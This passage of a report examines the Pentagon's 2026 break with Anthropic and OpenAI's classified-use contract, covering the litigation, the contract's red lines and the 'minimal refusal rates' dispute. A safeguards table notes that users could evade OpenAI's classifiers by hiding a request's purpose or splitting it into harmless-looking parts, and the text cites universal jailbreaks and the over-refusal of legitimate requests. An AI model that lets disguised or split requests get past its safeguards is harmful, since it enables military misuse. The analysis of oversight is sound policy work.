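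Critics of the September ruling worry about its reach. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

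On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

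### Replacing Claude

While the lawsuits continued, the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SiliconANGLE reported seven companies that month, probably referring to the same deals. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", and the Pentagon said they would prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier.

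In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren criticized how little the Pentagon had disclosed about the terms. She noted that its only evidence of success was usage figures, such as the more than 1.3 million employees who had used its AI tools in five months. She asked why it had chosen Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model, and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. She also cited reports that officials hoped the deals would pressure Anthropic, a former supplier, into giving way. If so, the deals had a purpose beyond keeping the Pentagon from depending on a single supplier.

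The move away from Claude took slightly longer than planned. On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). A week later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, confirmed that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" and said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

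Sankar sells the system that had depended on Claude, and Michael helped run the campaign against Anthropic, so both had reasons to describe the change as painless. Still, the military took only about seven months to replace a model it had used in combat. That is good evidence for the Pentagon's policy of keeping several suppliers, and it also means OpenAI could be replaced.

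## Limits on military use and the dispute over them

Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules seemed to exclude work for the Pentagon. Its usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January, OpenAI rewrote the policy and removed "military and warfare". The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported.

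OpenAI said its old ban on "military" use had been unclear. The company was already working with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it was uncertain whether the ban allowed that work. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that the narrower wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work didn't count as weapons development. She called the distinction between the two "disingenuous", because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

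OpenAI's weapons rule was still in force in June 2025, when the company promised that every use under its Pentagon agreement would follow OpenAI's policies. But OpenAI could change those policies, as it had in 2024.

### Applying the weapons rule

The rule clearly forbids asking a model to design a missile. Much military staff work is harder to classify.

A planner might ask a model to schedule fuel, spare parts and bomb deliveries for an air strike. The model would not operate a weapon, and the same schedule could serve a training exercise. Read literally, the rule allows this, but on Suchman's view the planner is using the model to help use a weapon.

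Target analysis comes closer to prohibited use. An analyst might ask a model to summarize intercepted messages and rank buildings by how likely they are to hold weapons. An officer still decides what to strike, but the ranking shapes the decision. When The Intercept asked the public version of ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, it declined. A request to summarize the same intelligence, with no mention of a strike, might well succeed.

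OpenAI gave cyber defense as an example of the Pentagon pilot's purpose, and the company's policy forbade unauthorized breaches of other people's systems. But a flaw that a model finds in the Pentagon's own software may also exist in an enemy's, so the same finding could be used for attack as well as defense.

In each case the answer depends on the user's purpose, which a model often cannot detect. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed in October 2025 includes a ban on "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Under that rule OpenAI's staff decide, and they can at least ask what a project is for. However, the limit then depends on approvals that outsiders never see.

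### The terms of February 2026

The amendment of 27 February 2026 for classified networks instead lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to specific bans, according to the clause that OpenAI published the next day. OpenAI summarized the bans as three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The published passages contain no general rule against using weapons. Unless an unpublished section restores one, an officer may use OpenAI's models to plan an ordinary air strike.

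The contract wording is also narrower than the red lines. The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the ban doesn't apply. The ban on other high-stakes decisions has the same condition.

The main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center report, explains that the directive permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review them, but the department can waive the review for "urgent military need". In 2019 the department disclosed that no weapon had ever been required to undergo the review.

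A drone competition shows how much the wording matters. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million competition for technology to direct drone swarms on a commander's orders. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful entry planned to use an OpenAI model to turn voice commands into machine-readable instructions. If a commander picks the target and the model only translates, the model is arguably not directing the drones "independently". This use might still cross OpenAI's broader red line, and a bad translation could send the drones to the wrong place.

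The original surveillance clause banned "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of U.S. persons, broadly citizens and permanent residents. EFF, a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide. On 2 March, after heavy criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording that forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon understands this to cover deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. The new wording is better because it does not depend on the surveillance being "unconstrained" and deals directly with purchased data.

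OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the hasty announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The company's head of robotics, Kalinowski, resigned on 7 March. She objected that OpenAI had rushed the announcement "without the guardrails defined", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal*.

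### How the safeguards could fail

OpenAI argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's, because it relied on more than contract language.

| Safeguard | What it should stop | Who can check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | Unlawful uses and those the contract specifically bans | OpenAI and the Pentagon; outsiders have only excerpts | The Pentagon reads a vague term in its own favor |
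| Cloud-only deployment | Running a model on board a weapon | OpenAI, if it controls where the models run | A model in a data center sends instructions to a weapon |
| Safety stack | Requests that OpenAI's software recognizes as crossing a red line | OpenAI | A user hides the purpose or splits the task into harmless-looking parts |
| OpenAI staff with security clearances | Misuse that the software misses | The staff, if they can see the work | They lack access, or the power to intervene |
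| Exclusion of intelligence agencies | Use by the NSA and similar agencies | The Pentagon, and perhaps OpenAI | Another military unit does the work for them |

OpenAI said its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because the models would be deployed only in the cloud, and such weapons would need a model on an "edge" device, such as a drone's own computer. Cloud-only deployment is an obstacle for a drone that must keep fighting after it loses its connection, but it does not stop a model in a data center from choosing targets for a weapon that stays connected.

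The safety stack includes classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found "universal jailbreaks", or ways around a model's safeguards, for every system it tested. The legal problem may be more serious. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, but the published clause lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. The article also quotes Tillipman, the procurement scholar, who asked, "If the safety stack blocks a lawful use, which provision controls?" OpenAI has not published the language that would settle the conflict.

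Cleared staff could ask about the purpose of a suspicious project, which software cannot do well. But classified work is divided into compartments, and a clearance does not give someone access to all of them. Altman told employees that Hegseth would have final authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report cited in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. If OpenAI's staff object and the Pentagon insists, the company's clearest remedy is to terminate the contract, which it says it could do if the government broke the terms. Given what happened to Anthropic, doing so would be damaging to OpenAI.

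### Critics and OpenAI's replies

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that nothing in the released text prevented the Pentagon from changing the policies the contract relies on (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits.

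The published clause gives little support for that reply. It gives a date for only one policy, the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing. The ban on directing autonomous weapons refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", and the surveillance passage refers to "applicable" directives, without a date. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably argue that these words mean the rules in force when someone uses the system. An unpublished section may freeze the rules as OpenAI describes, but even then the frozen directive would allow some autonomous weapons.

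The word "intentionally" poses a different problem because the government often collects Americans' data while targeting foreigners and calls the collection incidental. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent were Americans, the military had data on nearly a million of them, arguably without deliberate surveillance. Laperruque adds that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching it afterward. The laws named in the clause also do not generally define "tracking" or "monitoring", he writes.

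OpenAI's staff gave firmer assurances than the agreement's text contains. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, said the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk data on Americans bought from brokers. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority for such work. That was wrong. Transformer points out that the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk phone location data and believed it needed no warrant. The March wording strengthens Barak's position because it covers the "use" of purchased data as well as its purchase, but it does not settle the incidental cases.

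OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the services without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction, given those agencies' history of buying data. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the restriction was in the contract, because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. The Intercept discloses that Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But the contract language OpenAI quoted did not include the restriction.

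The full contract text would make these arguments easier to settle. Mulligan told one critic that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". A State Department official wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026). Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, suggested to The Intercept that OpenAI might know its red lines were weak, or that it and the Pentagon might read the contract differently. Different readings would explain why the Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day it punished Anthropic over similar limits. When the contract papers came out in September, The Intercept quoted OpenAI as saying that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

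### "Minimal refusal rates"

The released papers started another dispute, over a document labeled modification P00003. OpenAI was to test and refine "mission models", which the document defines as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept, OpenAI and the government signed a separate form on 6 February 2026 that records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003.

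The government's lawyer withdrew the confirmation that this was the signed contract only after the outlet had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer at first said only that the Pentagon needed more time to investigate, and later promised to provide the correct version. It does not appear to have become public by early December 2026.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

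The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because the word "active" leaves open the possibility that the phrase was in a signed version that a later amendment replaced. The signature form doesn't settle the matter either, because two drafts of the same modification could both carry the number P00003. OpenAI's own account establishes that the Pentagon asked for the wording.

An ordinary explanation for the request is that public models decline many questions about explosives, weapons and hacking that bomb disposal teams and malware analysts ask every day. Companies train the models this way because they can't tell who is asking. OpenAI already lets vetted government cyber defenders use versions of its models with fewer guardrails, CNN reported.

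A lower refusal rate also does not mean that safeguards have been removed. Outside the model, classifiers and access controls can still block a request that the model would answer, and human reviewers can block it or use usage records to investigate it. Engineers can also reduce mistaken refusals, such as a refusal to explain how to defuse a mine, while keeping justified ones.

But "minimal refusal rates" makes no such distinction, so a model that helps with an illegal request scores better than one that declines. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase was probably "referring to little or no safeguards". It need not mean that, but a contract that rewarded fewer refusals without protecting justified ones would have pushed OpenAI toward weaker safeguards.

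### The case for supplying the military

OpenAI writes in its 2026 national security principles that democracies "should not be left without these tools" while adversaries use them with less regard for rights and law. If frontier AI gives armies a large advantage, a country without it could lose a war or fail to deter one, but the Pentagon has published little evidence of how large the advantage is. The argument also doesn't establish on what terms companies should supply AI, since Anthropic was providing models for classified work while keeping its two bans.

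A second premise is that the tools are useful. Militaries produce huge amounts of text, and language models can search and summarize it quickly. According to Breaking Defense, the US Army has used generative AI to turn presidential orders for aid to Ukraine into entries in its equipment tracking system. Military leaders credit Project Maven with greatly shortening the time it takes to find and strike targets. Toh and Ayoub, who criticize the Pentagon's approach, accept that AI may help with maintenance and supply.

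The last premise is that OpenAI should not be the "sole" judge of who gets its tools, as Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. Khlaaf shares part of this concern. She worries that private companies can make decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility. But control by an elected government requires legislators and courts to know what the military is doing. OpenAI concedes that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power and weakening the checks on it.

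### The case against

Critics' first concern is that the models may not be reliable enough. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 report that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. These figures are weak evidence about the language models of late 2026 because they concern older image recognition. The report's point about automation bias depends less on the technology's age. Operators under pressure tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgment. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute reviewing each target it generated. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but people could also become less likely to catch those that remain.

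Responsibility becomes harder to assign when a machine contributes to a decision. If a model misreads a report, an analyst passes it on and a commander orders a strike on civilians, each can blame someone else. Toh and Ayoub note that Directive 3000.09 does not settle how to divide blame among operators, commanders and developers. The developer may not know its model was involved. The Intercept reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a US strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Supporters can answer that a commander remains responsible for an order whatever software helped prepare it, but that principle is useful only if investigators can reconstruct what the software did.

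Companies can also influence the policies that govern their products. Toh and Ayoub note that technology executives, including one from OpenAI, advise the Army on AI as reserve officers, and that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman is among the backers of a political fund that opposes slowing AI. Large sums are at stake, with more than $5.8 billion earmarked in one fiscal year for nine AI firms' defense work (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The Pentagon needs the companies' technical advice, but it could also pay for independent advice.

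Secrecy makes all of these problems harder to detect. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls AI inside national security agencies a "double black box", because outsiders can't see how either the agencies or the models work. Toh and Ayoub argue that proprietary products and obscure contracts add a third box. They accept that some details must remain secret but want the Pentagon to publish unclassified summaries of how it uses AI, whether it has tested the systems and what contractors do. Their report criticizes adoption without enough checks, and most of its demands, including this one, are compatible with supplying the military.

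### Congress asks for the terms

On 23 March 2026, Senator Warren, a member of the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth and Altman seeking the contract's terms. She accused OpenAI of rushing into a deal that appeared to give officials "free rein" to spy on Americans or build autonomous weapons, and asked both men for answers by 6 April. This is the harshest reading of the contract, since the published clause does contain limits, but those limits are qualified in ways that make her concern reasonable. A week earlier she had asked Hegseth about xAI's access to classified systems, citing Grok's "apparent lack of adequate guardrails" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok*, 2026).

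Warren wrote to Hegseth again on 6 July, while Congress was still waiting for the contract terms. She asked whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as those of 28 February, whether the contracts allowed incidental surveillance, and whether the department planned to change Directive 3000.09.

In a letter of the same day to seven other suppliers, Warren (2026) asked how much of the military's requests and the models' answers their cleared staff could see, and whether those staff could stop a use that crossed a red line or would learn of it only afterward. She requested replies by 20 July, but a single senator's letter cannot compel a company or the Pentagon to answer. Congress as a whole has gone further on one narrow point, requiring the department since 2025 to tell the defense committees whenever it waives Directive 3000.09 and to explain why.
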